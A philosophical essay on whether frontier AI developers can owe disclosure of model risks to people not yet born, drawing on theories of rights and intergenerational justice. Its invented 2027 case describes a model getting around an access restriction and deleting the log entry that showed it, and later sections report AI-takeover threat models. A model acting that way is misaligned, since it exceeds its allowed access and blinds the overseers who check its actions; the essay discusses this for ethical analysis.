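# Whether AI developers can owe risk disclosure to future generations

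## What it would mean to disclose AI risks to people not yet born

Whether AI developers can owe risk disclosure to future generations is a question of intergenerational justice, the field of philosophy that studies what people alive at one time owe to people who live at another. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies learn things about the dangers of their models that outsiders do not know, and the question is whether they can owe that knowledge to people who will exist but have not yet been born. Philosophers have written at length about what the living owe future people in savings, natural resources and climate, but very little about disclosure by AI companies. Most answers therefore have to extend an argument made about something else, and it is not obvious which of those arguments still hold when applied to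 disclosure.

Suppose that in 2027 a frontier developer tests a new model a few weeks before launch. In one test, the model works in a simulated office, gets around a restriction on its access, and deletes the log entry that would have shown this. Two testers write a memo asking for a delay. Their managers read it, disagree, and launch on schedule. The company publishes the overall score from the test but doesn't mention the deletion or the memo. A woman born in 2060 asks, at twenty-five, what the company knew. Did anyone owe her an answer, and what would the company have had to do in 2027 for her to get one?

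The story involves a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write, program and answer questions on most subjects. The test is an evaluation, a structured attempt to find out what a model can do, or what it tends to do when nobody stops it. The results are often judgement calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes an evaluation in which experts worked out catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. Two of the chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0.

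A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, its safeguards and the evaluations behind both. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models together. The release decision is the choice to let people use the model, including which people and under what safeguards. Anthropic released this model to the public with blocks on dangerous biology and hacking, and to vetted users with fewer blocks. Developers have, or should have, a decision rationale, which records the reasons for the release decision and the objections that managers overruled. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw on the history of nuclear power to argue that official guidance on AI risk should require developers to document their risk trade-offs and the reasons for them.

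The woman's case is invented, but parts of it have happened. Before publishing a risk report on 14 August 2026, Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft left anything out. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review, which Anthropic also published, identified an incident that the company had redacted in full. The model rated that incident among the most informative about alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its makers intend) and concluded that "the public record is poorer for its absence". The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about the report's risk rating.

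In such cases, a fuller version of the public text may exist. Anthropic (2025) said in an earlier pilot report that it had cut passages that would help people misuse its models or would reveal commercial secrets for too little public benefit, and that it had shown the uncut text to METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) likewise draws on a version of a later report that includes five passages the public cannot read. Readers today can therefore find out that passages are missing and who has seen them, but readers in 2085 could see those passages only if somebody had kept the full text.

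### Owing it to someone

A duty is directed when one party owes it to another, so that breaking it wrongs that other party. In *Two concepts of directed obligation*, de Kenessey (2024) gives the example of phoning one's mother on her birthday. A son who forgets wrongs his mother, but not the neighbours who may disapprove. An undirected duty, such as the duty to give to charity, concerns people without being owed to any of them. Someone who never gives may be failing in a duty, yet no particular hungry person can say they were owed the money. In *What are Duties?*, Cruft (2026) notes that this category is controversial, since some philosophers think every duty is owed to somebody. He also counts businesses among the things that can have duties, as the question about AI developers presupposes.

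When one party owes another a directed duty, the other party holds a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, an employee has a claim that her employer pay her wages if and only if the employer has a duty to her to do so.

Whether a developer's duty to disclose is directed, meaning owed to future people themselves, matters most when something has gone wrong or the developer had a good excuse. De Kenessey imagines a person who promises a friend comments on a draft by Friday and breaks the promise because his child needs to go to hospital. He was right to break it, but he still owes the friend an explanation and some attempt to make up for it. Similarly, a developer may be right to withhold a test result that would help someone build a weapon. If it owed the result to future people, it would still owe them an account of what it withheld and why, perhaps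 once the details were harmless. If the duty was undirected, nobody in 2085 would have the standing to ask for that account as her due. *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* adds that the person who was owed the duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. By the time future people could receive an apology, the developer may no longer exist.

### Warnings, records and the timing of the danger

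A developer might disclose risks to future generations by leaving a warning or a record. A warning is a message meant to help its reader avoid a danger that still exists. A record is preserved evidence of what people knew, tested and decided, and it is useful even if the danger no longer exists. In the invented case, a warning might be a notice that software built on the 2027 model hides its own failures and should not run a water plant. The record would be the test logs, the memo and the managers' reply to it.

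Records can let a developer investigate a risk that it did not know to warn about. Anthropic's August report contains a small example. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the traffic of some 50,000 contractors, who generated around 133 million exchanges. As The Next Web recounts, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging of suspicious traffic, so only the raw transcripts remained to search. Anthropic searched them, flagged 1,197 as high risk, and found no clearly concerning misuse in those its staff read. It also raised the risk rating it had published in February from very low to low. Anthropic could not have warned anyone about the gap in February, because its risk assessment had not considered the platforms the contractors used, but it could investigate later because the transcripts still existed. This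 example spans only months, and keeping files readable for sixty years is harder.

How much either would help a future person depends on when the harm occurs. Some AI dangers will be over before she is born. For example, a model might help criminals carry out a cyberattack in 2028, after which the victims recover and the developer retires the model. Other dangers may persist and cause harm later. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a developer that releases them for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. A flawed system can also remain in a power grid or payment network for decades because replacing it is expensive. Kierans and colleagues point to a less visible route, in which models that a developer uses only internally gain a lasting foothold outside the company's systems.

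Some early events have results that later people cannot undo. In its system card, Anthropic assesses one such threat, in which an AI system with wide access and some ability to hide its actions does things that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". A small group might also use AI to seize power and keep it. People born afterwards would live with the outcome, and they could read a record of how it came about only if whoever was in control let it survive. Extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to read a record.

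| When the danger strikes | Example | What a warning could do for someone born in 2060 | What a record could do for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her birth, and then it ends | A cyberattack in 2028 | Nothing; there is no danger left to avoid | Let her learn what happened, who knew, and what to look for in newer technology |
| In her lifetime, after lying dormant | Weights that nobody can recall; a flawed system in a power grid | Let her avoid or repair it, if the message reaches her and she understands it | Help engineers to find the flaw and check whether it still exists |
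| Early, with results that nobody can undo | An AI takeover that leaves survivors | Nothing to prevent it | Let her learn how it came about, if those in control permit |
| Early, and it kills everyone | A pandemic from an engineered virus | Nothing; she is never born | Nothing |

A warning to the unborn can work as a warning only in the second row. It therefore matters how much falls in the other rows, and some well-informed people expect the worst dangers soon. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, said in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He explained that in a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would do no better than a private person trying to stop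 the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development goes on as fast as possible. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and that even the survivors would see the end of human self-determination.

Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, though he stressed on a podcast the following week that he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes his podcast estimate for the next twelve months as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". These are one man's judgements, but the point about timing does not depend on their accuracy. Three years from the lecture is November 2029, and a period ten times as long would end in 2056, still before the woman in the example is born.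 If a takeover comes on anything like that schedule, only people already alive when the developer has the evidence could act on a warning about it.

If the harm never occurs, a person born later will be free to ask about the risk that earlier people took on her behalf. She will need a record of that risk to get an answer, but a near miss leaves few traces unless somebody decides to keep them.

### How future people differ from contemporaries

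The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes four ways in which relations with future people differ from relations among contemporaries. Each affects disclosure, so the woman is not just a distant member of the public.

People whose lives do not overlap cannot exchange anything with each other. Customers, regulators and investors can give a developer something in return for information, such as money, a licence or trust. A person born in 2060 can give nothing to the developer of 2027, so if justice is a matter of fair dealing between parties who cooperate, it is unclear how it applies to her. Some philosophers reply that reciprocity can be indirect, so that people repay what they received from their predecessors by giving to their successors.

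Future people also can never exert power over the developers whose decisions affect them. In 2026 the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent Anthropic a follow-up letter about security incidents involving its models. It listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it beforehand. Future people cannot follow up in this way with the staff of 2027, or vote against the politicians who let a matter drop. They also cannot release a developer from a duty, so it can never claim that they agreed to its silence.

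Present choices also affect which people will exist in the future, because they affect who meets whom and when they have children. The encyclopedia's example is Erasmus, the European student exchange programme. The European Commission credits it with perhaps a million babies, most of whom would very likely not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A widely used AI model that changes where people work and whom they talk to could plausibly have a similar effect. This raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a policy may determine who is born, so that the people it later hurts would not have existed without it.

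Finally, a developer cannot know who its future readers will be or what sort of AI they will live with. Planners of nuclear waste sites have long faced the same problem with whoever might one day dig there. But some predictions are safer for the far future than for next year, such as that a policy will have changed or a resource will have run out. Similarly, a developer can be fairly sure that by 2085 its file formats will be obsolete and its product names will mean nothing to most people, and it can prepare its documents accordingly.

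Philosophers who take these features seriously have reached different conclusions, and extending their arguments to AI developers gives three positions. The first is that future people will have claims once they exist, and that a developer can violate those claims today by hiding or destroying what it knows. The second is that nothing can be owed to people who do not exist, so any duty to keep evidence for them must be undirected or owed to somebody else. The third is that the developer owes disclosure to living people, who hold it in trust for later ones. In a similar example, which Cruft takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, the British state owes child benefit to parents for the sake of the child.

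## The view that future people have a claim to be warned

A woman born in 2060 will never be able to demand anything from the developer of 2027 or release it from a duty. Anyone who thinks the developer can still wrong her by keeping quiet needs an account of rights that does not depend on such powers, and the interest theory of rights offers one. On this theory, a right protects some interest of the person who holds it, meaning something that makes her life go better or worse. She can hold the right whether or not she is able to demand or waive it. A newborn baby, for example, has a right that nobody injure her, though she cannot insist on it. (Supporters of the rival will theory, who tie a right to control over someone else's duty, have trouble giving rights to babies or to future people.)

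### Two versions of the interest theory

*The Interest Theory of Rights at the Margins* (Bowen, 2022) compares the two main versions of the interest theory using an example in which Ann has a right that Beth not hit her. For Joseph Raz, Ann has this right because her interest in not being hit is a sufficient reason, other things being equal, to put Beth under a duty. Matthew Kramer's version is less demanding. Beth's duty must protect an interest of Ann's, but that interest need not be the reason the duty exists.

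In his later work, Kramer looks at what typically benefits a being like the right-holder, so a duty can pass his test even if it does her no good on a particular occasion. Suppose a friend has promised to meet Bowen at a bar. Bowen might be better off if the friend stayed away that night, because he would get more work done the next day, but he normally benefits when the friend turns up.

On Raz's version, a defender of the woman's claim has to show that her interest in a warning is weighty enough to create a duty. On Kramer's version, the duty has to come from somewhere else, such as a statute that makes developers publish their test results, and the defender has to show that publication typically benefits people in her position. On either version, a developer that broke a duty it owed her would wrong her. Bowen, writing about duties to the dead, adds that resentment would be a fitting response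 to such a wrong. The dead cannot feel that resentment themselves, but the woman could.

### From future interests to present duties

Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that it makes sense to speak of unborn people's rights against the living. He first distinguishes a duty to something from a duty regarding it. The Taj Mahal's caretakers have duties regarding the building but not to it, because it has no good of its own. He argues that only beings that have or can have interests can hold rights, because a being without interests cannot be represented or benefited for its own sake.

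People born five centuries from now will pass this test when they arrive, since they will want living space, fertile soil and fresh air. Feinberg thinks the law already protects interests of this kind before they exist. If someone negligently injures a child in the womb, the child can sue after birth. He compares this to a gardener fencing a flower bed before anything has come up. The rights of future people are contingent on their coming into existence, and do not include a right to be born. If everyone alive agreed never to have children, Feinberg would call it a tragedy, but he thinks it would violate nobody's rights.

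Norbert Hoerster put forward an argument in 1991 that avoids giving future people any rights in the present. Lukas Meyer sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Future people will have rights once they exist.
2. Those rights will depend on the interests they have then.
3. What people do now can severely set back those interests.
4. Severely setting back a person's interests can violate her rights.
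5. So people now can violate rights that future people will have, and those rights limit what people may do now.

Critics reply that someone who does not exist cannot have anything, including rights. The real dispute is whether a right can limit actions taken before that right exists. The argument assumes only that it can, and does not require the woman to have rights in 2027.

The word "severely" also limits which AI risks developers would owe later people a warning about. A developer that doesn't tell them about a clumsy chatbot has not severely set back their interests, but it may well have if it doesn't tell them that a system in their water supply hides its own faults.

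Henry Shue (2015), in *Last Opportunities*, defends the assumption about timing with ordinary cases. Shue's father had been dead for over fifty years, but Shue thought he still owed it to his father to keep certain promises. He argues that a duty can also begin before the person it is owed to is born. If a man will have a daughter next year and needs twenty-five years to save for her education, he has to start before she is born to have the money in time for university.

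Shue is writing about climate change, where emissions can make a rise in sea level unavoidable centuries before it happens. There can also be a last opportunity to preserve evidence about AI. If the developer of 2027 deletes its test logs in 2030, nobody in 2085 can recover them, however strong their right to know what the logs contained.

### Whether a trap needs a sign

So far the argument supports a right not to be harmed. A right to be told is a further step, and Feinberg, who was writing about soil and air, had no reason to take it. An example from Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, an essay of 1983, is a good place to start. Parfit says he would be to blame if he left a man-trap on his land and ten years later it maimed a child of five. He gives the example alongside that of a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries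 later and kills or injures thousands. In both cases the victims did not exist at the time of the choice, and Parfit thinks this makes no moral difference. (He assumes that the same people would have been born whatever the technician did. Choices that affect who is born raise the non-identity problem.)

Parfit does not say what the landowner should have done instead. Presumably he should have removed the trap, which would have made a sign unnecessary. If he cannot or will not remove it, whether the child keeps her leg depends largely on whether she, or somebody looking after her, knows where it is. They cannot easily find out for themselves, because the trap is meant to go unseen. The landowner already knows, and he could put up a sign in an afternoon. On Raz's test, the child's interest seems strong enough to put him under a duty to warn. Because the duty rests on her interest, he owes it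 to her.

A neighbour who has noticed the trap should probably warn the child too, but he did not put her in danger. The landowner created her need for the warning, so giving it is part of what he owes her for making her surroundings dangerous. The man-trap is therefore a better model for AI developers than a case in which someone merely happens to know about a risk. This argument extends Parfit's, and it holds only if the danger is serious and still present, and if the people exposed to it cannot readily detect it themselves.

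English law once treated real man-traps in something like this way. Landowners set these large steel traps with toothed jaws for poachers, mostly between 1770 and the 1820s, according to the Museum of Cornish Life (2025). They had to give notice of the traps, according to the North Hertfordshire Museum's *Man traps and spring guns at Burymead*. They also had to give notice of spring guns, which fired when someone touched a wire. In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), a man had set a spring gun in his walled garden after thieves stole flowers from it. The gun injured someone who had gone in after a stray peafowl and had no notice of the gun. At common law, an injured trespasser's right to compensation depended on whether he had been given notice. Judges took the lack of a notice as a sign that the owner wanted to hurt people rather than keep them out.

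But a notice did not make the traps acceptable, and Parliament banned almost all of them in 1827. The *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, which the Irish Statute Book still carries, made it a crime to set a man-trap meant or likely to cause grievous harm to "a trespasser or other person", or knowingly to leave one in place. Parfit's example shows why a sign cannot replace care, since few five-year-olds could read it. A warning can also shift the burden to the people at risk. Telling people not to eat the fish from a polluted river is much cheaper than cleaning the river, but it leaves the people who fish there to avoid the harm themselves.

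Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, is close to a real version of Parfit's case. The chemical company Hooker buried waste there before selling the land in 1953. According to the Online Ethics Center, Hooker knew about the hazard but did nothing to tell the families who later owned homes on the site. By 1978, residents had seen chemicals seeping up in and around their property. Their children had not been born when Hooker sold the land. The company later admitted in testimony that it had kept quiet because it feared a warning would look like accepting liability, even though it had put a clause about liability in the deed of sale. The residents' children had never agreed to that clause, whatever its effect between Hooker and the buyer.

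A sign may also be worth having for reasons other than safety. T. M. Scanlon's 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, begin from the thought that it can make a crucial moral difference whether an outcome resulted from someone's own choice. A walker who reads the sign and enters the field anyway has chosen to run the risk, but one who crosses when the trap is unmarked has not, whether or not they step on it.

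This suggests a broader ground for a right to know. Philosophers of risk, including Meyer in work with Harald Stelzer, have asked how to assess actions that risk violating someone's rights. If exposing a person to such a risk needs a justification, then plausibly she should also be able to learn about it, because otherwise she can neither object to it nor prepare for it. But this argument proves less than the argument from the trap. A person's interest in knowing about every risk she runs is weaker than her interest in not losing a leg, and it is harder to believe that it alone could bind a developer for sixty years.

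### Signs addressed to whoever comes

A developer cannot know who will need its warning. Feinberg answers this worry by arguing that people can sometimes tell that shadowy shapes in the distance are human without knowing who or how many they are, and that this is enough to make it wrong to throw bombs in their direction. It seems equally wrong not to shout a warning if the bombs are already in the ground.

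The warning label on a bottle of bleach is for anyone who picks it up, including someone born after the factory filled it. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, sets out a detailed duty to warn strangers. An army that lays anti-personnel mines which do not disarm themselves must keep civilians out of the area and mark it. The marking has to be durable and visible at least to "a person who is about to enter", whoever that person is and whenever they were born. The treaty's annex also covers international signs for minefields, as the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs notes in *CCW Amended Protocol II*. The treaty shows that lawmakers can spell out a duty to warn without knowing whom the warning will reach. It does not prove that the person about to enter holds a claim, because states accept these duties towards one another.

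Ori Herstein (2009) explains in *The Identity and (Legal) Rights of Future Generations* how future people could have rights as instances of a protected type, such as "person exposed to this hazard". General rules give rights to whoever fits a description. For example, a rule that drivers must stop at a crossing protects anyone who steps onto it, even if nobody could have identified that person in advance.

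Herstein does not think the generation of 2060 could hold the right as a group. He suggests that people who happen to be alive at the same time have about as much in common as people who eat tomatoes. He also sees a possible weakness in the metaphysics of the approach, so it is not a complete defence. But the approach fits warnings well, because a warning sign is already meant for whoever is in a particular situation.

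In *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, Pinto e Netto (2026) objects that climate litigation increasingly treats future generations as having rights now. She argues that the category is too vague for a court to identify who holds these rights or how far they extend. Hoerster's argument avoids part of this objection because it relies on rights that people will have later.

The problem of scope is harder to avoid, and it is worse for AI than for mines. "Do not walk here" is good advice to anyone at the edge of a minefield, but an AI developer would have to describe a danger that depends on where later people have installed its model, what they have connected it to and what other systems they use. The developer could owe them what it knows about the model's behaviour, but it could hardly owe them a complete list of those dangers.

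Even a good warning will miss some people. Alex Voorhoeve discusses a case of Scanlon's in which officials warn a town's citizens to stay indoors during the excavation of hazardous waste. One resident, Walker, never gets the message and is harmed. Another, Curious, goes to look at the site because the warning made her curious. If people had a claim to actually receive a warning, the officials would have failed Walker however hard they tried, and a developer writing for 2085 would fail almost everyone. It is more reasonable to say that people have a claim to a serious effort to reach them, one that takes some account of people like Curious.

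### What the view would demand of a developer

In the invented case from 2027, the developer did not disclose that its model had deleted the log entry. If the model, or software built on it, could still be in use decades later, this view would require the developer to say what the model did, under what conditions, and how to recognise the same behaviour in a copy. The disclosure would need to be in a form with some chance of lasting, so a system card that disappears when the company redesigns its website would not be enough.

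Living people could not release the developer from this duty. Customers can accept its terms of use, a regulator can approve the launch and investors can vote against disclosure, but none of them can give up a right that belongs to somebody else. The clause in Hooker's deed could not waive other people's rights either.

The developer also could not set the duty aside merely because disclosure was awkward. Its reason for silence would have to outweigh the interest in avoiding a serious danger. Hooker's reason, fear of being sued, is not strong enough. The risk that a test result would help someone make a weapon could be strong enough, especially since the weapon's victims might be future people.

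When Anthropic cut passages from its pilot risk report, it cited misuse and commercial secrecy. A defender of this view would find the first reason much easier to accept, and would expect the company to release the passages once they were harmless. Similarly, the mines treaty lets enemy forces withhold the locations of their mines while they are on each other's territory, but requires them to disclose those locations as soon as their security interests permit.

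A developer could escape a duty to warn by not looking for dangers. Parfit's technician had no leak to report because he never checked the tank. A developer that skipped its evaluations would likewise have little to disclose, and would come off better than a careful competitor. The duty to warn therefore makes sense only together with a duty to look for serious dangers, which comes from the more basic right not to be harmed. Because of that right, a developer that gave an honest warning would still not be permitted to release a dangerous model. It would have to do what it could to make the model safe, as an army has to clear its mines as well as mark them.

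Feinberg allows in a footnote that some future interests may be too remote to deserve protection now. The law lets a man leave property to his unborn child, but it does not let him lock up his fortune for a hundred years for distant descendants, because living people would lose the use of it in the meantime. This is a weaker reason for limiting a duty to warn, since storing and translating a warning costs money but does not stop living people from reading it.

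The claim to be warned may be more naturally limited to dangers that later people cannot detect themselves. By 2085, engineers may be able to find the faults in a model from 2027 within minutes. If so, the developer's description of the faults would add little. But the engineers would still need to know that an old model was running inside a water plant, because better tools would not help them if they didn't know there was a model to examine.

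### Readers who cannot act on a warning

The argument from the trap works because the child's family can keep her away from the trap. Suppose instead that by 2085 every bank and power station depends on systems with the same flaw, and nobody can remove them without causing a disaster. The woman reads the developer's warning but can do nothing about the flaw. Her interest in safety is as strong as ever, but the warning does not serve it. On Raz's version, it is then hard to see how that interest could give the developer a duty to warn her. A warning might even make her life worse by frightening her.

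Defenders can reply that complete helplessness is rare. Someone who cannot remove a flawed system may still be able to keep a backup water supply, move away, or vote against installing more of the same. In 2027 the developer cannot tell which of its later readers will be able to take such steps. If it owes a warning to anyone exposed to the danger, it has to issue one for the sake of those who can use it, and the others will receive it too. This gives the developer a good reason to issue the warning, but it owes that duty to the people who can act, so a helpless reader would have no complaint of her own if the warning were never issued.

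Kramer's version seems to handle the future person's case better. Warnings about hidden dangers typically benefit human beings, so she could hold a claim to one even if it is useless to her, just as Bowen can hold his friend to a promise on a night when Bowen would rather be working. But Bowen does not see why, if the test is what benefits human beings in general, breaking the duty should wrong one particular person rather than everyone like her. This is a serious problem for a view that is supposed to explain why the developer owes the warning to her.

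Extinction is the extreme case of this problem. If an engineered virus kills everyone in 2040, a developer that kept quiet about the danger will have wronged the people who died, but not the woman, who is never born. On Feinberg's account, nobody can complain on behalf of people who never come to exist. The claims of future people therefore give a developer no reason to disclose a risk of extinction, even though extinction would prevent any future people from existing.

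If the danger has passed, or nobody can escape it, a claim to disclosure would have to rest on some interest other than safety. Feinberg mentions one in his discussion of the dead. He thinks people should not tell malicious lies even about Nero, mainly because people alive now would want to know the truth about the past.

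## The view that nothing can be owed to people who do not exist

Some philosophers think a developer in 2027 cannot owe anything to a woman who will be born in 2060, because she does not exist yet. Richard De George argued in 1981 that future people cannot have rights now because they do not exist now. He thought this followed from "the briefest analysis" of the verb "to have" in the present tense. Ruth Macklin wrote in the same year that rights belong to actual people, and that future people are only possible people until they exist. Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek wrote in 2001, "Unborn people simply cannot have anything."

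In *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, Griffith (2017) reduces Beckerman and Pasek's reasoning to two premises: future people do not exist, and whatever does not exist cannot have rights. Beckerman and Pasek accept the uncomfortable implication that planting a bomb set to go off in two hundred years would not violate anyone's right not to be harmed. They agree that the bomb would harm many people, but argue that the victims had no rights when the bomber planted it.

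Griffith replies that the victims have rights when the bomb goes off, and that planting it is part of what violates those rights. A right and its matching duty can exist at different times, so the woman can have her right in 2085 and the developer its duty in 2027. Like Hoerster's argument, this one is therefore compatible with De George's point about the present tense.

Earl (2011), in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations*, thinks a duty to someone requires that person to exist. On this view, even if a future person's right need not exist until 2085, the developer cannot have a duty to her in 2027. Earl's daughter was five when he wrote, and he thinks he owes it to her not to waste resources that she will need in 2091, when she is eighty-five. If she has a daughter, that granddaughter may need the same resources in the same year, but Earl concludes that he owes the granddaughter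 nothing because she does not exist yet.

Griffith answers with eternalism, the theory that past, present and future things are all equally real. On this theory, the woman exists in 2060 and after, much as a person in Peru exists in Peru, and the developer can owe her something despite her distance in time, just as it could if she were distant in space. Earl thinks this changes the subject, because by "exist" he means "exist now". But Griffith points out that an eternalist will then deny that someone has to exist now to have rights.

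It would be odd if we needed a theory of time before we could judge the ethics of bombs and nuclear waste. Even people who think that only the present is real have to explain how someone can be the great-grandchild of a person who died before they were born. Whatever explains that relation might also explain how one person can owe something to another when the two never live at the same time.

Earl's rule also gives a strange result for AI. A girl born in the week of the 2027 launch will be fifty-eight in 2085. She and the woman of twenty-five will drink water from the same plant, whose software has a hidden fault. Under Earl's rule, the developer can owe a warning to the older woman but not to the younger one, although both face the same danger for the same reason. In practice, the difference may not matter for a long time, because some people alive in 2027 will live into the next century,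 and a warning that reaches them will probably reach their younger neighbours too.

De George, Beckerman and Pasek also argue that nobody can have a right to something that no longer exists. If Billy smashes Tommy's toy, Tommy may have a right to compensation but not to the toy, and future people likewise cannot have a right to oil that their ancestors have burned. By the same reasoning, a developer that deleted its test logs in 2030 would prevent anyone born later from having a right to them. Griffith replies that what matters is whether the person with the duty could have carried it out when it applied. The developer could have done so in 2030 by keeping the logs.

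### Letting someone off

H. L. A. Hart, a leading defender of the will theory of rights, thought that having a right means having control over someone else's duty. *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* (Sreenivasan 2005) lists the three powers Hart had in mind. A homeowner who has hired a builder can release him from the job. If he fails to do the work, she can decide whether to take him to court. If he then owes her compensation, she can waive it. The woman born in 2060 can do none of this in 2027, and Hillel Steiner, another will theorist, concludes that future people have no rights against the living.

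Steiner has some doubts about this result. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) imagine an adult who will come into existence tomorrow and a bomb set today that is certain to kill her. They find it "at least arguable" that setting the bomb wrongs her, although she has no rights today. They leave the matter open, but say that if rights protect only choices, there may be no questions of justice between generations that do not overlap.

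The best reply is that too many people would lack rights if the will theory were true. Someone in a coma cannot waive or enforce anything, but as Sreenivasan says, a thief who robs her still breaks a duty he owes her. Some rights, such as a worker's right to safe conditions, also seem stronger because their holders cannot give them up. Nigel Simmonds, who defends the theory, accepts that the criminal law gives nobody a right against murder, since victims have no control over that prohibition, though he thinks people can waive the moral duty not to kill them. The developer gains little if the woman lacks a right to a warning only in the sense that everybody lacks a legal right not to be murdered.

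Another reply applies to companies but not to generations. The people who work for the developer in 2027 may all be dead by 2085, but the company could still be in business, or another firm could have taken over its obligations. The woman could then sue it, if the law allowed, or decide to let the matter drop. Simmonds thinks that a person who has kept only some of Hart's powers still has a right, so a will theorist might have to grant her one. But she would lose it if the company went bankrupt in 2050, and a developer could escape its duties by winding itself up.

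### Getting nothing back

The essayist Joseph Addison wrote in 1714, "I would fain see Posterity do something for us," a line that Hubin (1976) quotes in *Justice and Future Generations*. David Gauthier built a theory on a similar idea, holding that the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would accept because each of them gains from cooperating. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, explains that people whose lives never overlap are a problem for this theory because later people can neither benefit earlier ones nor punish them for breaking the bargain.

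David Heyd also connects justice with cooperation, and thinks a social contract cannot be extended to cover everyone. In *A Value or an Obligation?* (2009), he concludes that people drawing up a contract cannot use the contract itself to settle whose interests it should cover. If so, one cannot bring the woman into the scope of justice just by imagining her as one of the people drawing it up.

The usual reply is that reciprocity can be indirect. Gosseries describes a version in which the living owe something to the next generation because they received something from the previous one, and must hand on at least as much as they inherited. A generation that keeps everything for itself is like a passenger who rides a railway others have paid for without buying a ticket.

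AI developers rely on work they inherited. They train their models on text that other people wrote, many of them long dead, and they use mathematics for free. They can also learn from the accident reports that people in older industries wrote. It seems fair to expect developers to leave similar reports behind.

However, indirect reciprocity is a poor basis for a duty to disclose. Gosseries compares only how much each generation hands on, counting technology, institutions and culture as well as natural resources. A developer that left behind a cheap new medicine could therefore destroy its test logs and still have passed on more than it received. Gosseries also notes that a first generation would owe nothing because it inherited nothing, and that every generation is the first to have the things it discovers. The results of tests on a new model are such discoveries. If developers owe a debt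 for what they inherited, they seem to owe it to the dead, in which case the woman would merely benefit from its repayment.

A better reply is to deny that justice depends on getting something back. Gosseries gives the example of someone born with several severe disabilities, who will give society less than they receive. Few people think that what others owe this person in justice depends on how much they can return. Reglitz, in *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational justice*, goes further and argues that duties of distributive justice do not require any shared social practice. If that is right, the woman's inability to do anything for the developer does not count against her.

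### Why a doctor has to tell

A further objection, specific to disclosure, is that duties to inform usually come from a relationship. Before an operation, a surgeon has to tell the patient about the risks, and Sreenivasan describes the patient as holding a claim to this information. The surgeon does not owe the same explanation to a stranger with the same illness. Similarly, a man selling a car may have to tell the buyer that the brakes are failing but need not tell everyone who reads the advertisement.

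A developer has no obvious comparable relationship with someone born in 2100. She is not a patient or a customer, she never agreed to the developer's terms, and she could not have invested in it. Hubin makes the general point that future people cannot get a claim on the living "in any of the ordinary ways", such as by making an agreement with them or doing them a favour.

A note at the end of Parfit's 1983 essay sharpens this objection. In the essay, Parfit argues that a choice can be open to moral objection even if it is worse for nobody who ever lives. In the note, he says this argument applies only to general duties to benefit people and to avoid harming them. It does not cover duties between particular people, such as those of promising, friendship and political representation.

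The woman's claim is therefore hard to defend whether disclosure is like keeping a promise or part of a general duty not to harm. Parfit's argument does not affect a duty like promise-keeping, but that duty would require the developer to have a relationship with a particular person who will not be born for decades. A general duty not to harm requires no such relationship, but Parfit's argument does apply to it, so the duty may concern how well future lives go without being owed to anyone who lives them.

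Suppose the developer tries to create the relationship by promising a regulator in 2027 that it will keep its logs for the benefit of later people. Sreenivasan discusses a promise to one's brother to pay one's sister £100. The brother clearly has a claim to have the promise kept. Hart denied that the sister has one too, though other philosophers disagree. Almost nobody thinks that the sister's child has a claim, even if the sister will spend the money on the child. Someone born in 2100 is in the sister's position at best, and perhaps in the child's. The regulator, like the brother, could also release the developer from the promise.

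The objection is right that a duty to inform requires some connection between the parties, but the connection does not have to be personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* mentions Gauthier's example of a lifeguard, whose job includes duties to help others. She has those duties to swimmers she has never met, including any who arrive after her shift begins. A person can also create a connection by creating a danger. The children at Love Canal had bought nothing from Hooker, but saying that it only had to inform its customers would have been a bad excuse for the company.

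Someone born in 2100 whose water plant still runs on the 2027 model is in much the same position as those children, because the developer put the hazard there and she is exposed to it. But this reply helps only people who face the danger or live with the damage it did. Someone born after the last copy of the model is gone, and whose life it never affected, may be curious about what the company knew, but on this account she is like the stranger on the bus. The missing relationship is therefore a weak objection to owing people a warning about a lasting danger, but a much stronger objection to owing them the records of a danger that is over.

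### Duties without a claimant

One can deny that the developer owes the woman anything and still hold that it may not do as it likes. Beckerman and Pasek think that governments should take the interests of future people into account, but deny that these take priority over the interests of the living. Steiner and Vallentyne say that an act can be just, in the sense that it violates nobody's rights, and still be morally wrong. Earl still believes in what he calls non-directed obligations, such as the obligation not to waste water or fuel, and thinks that all the main traditions in ethics can accommodate them.

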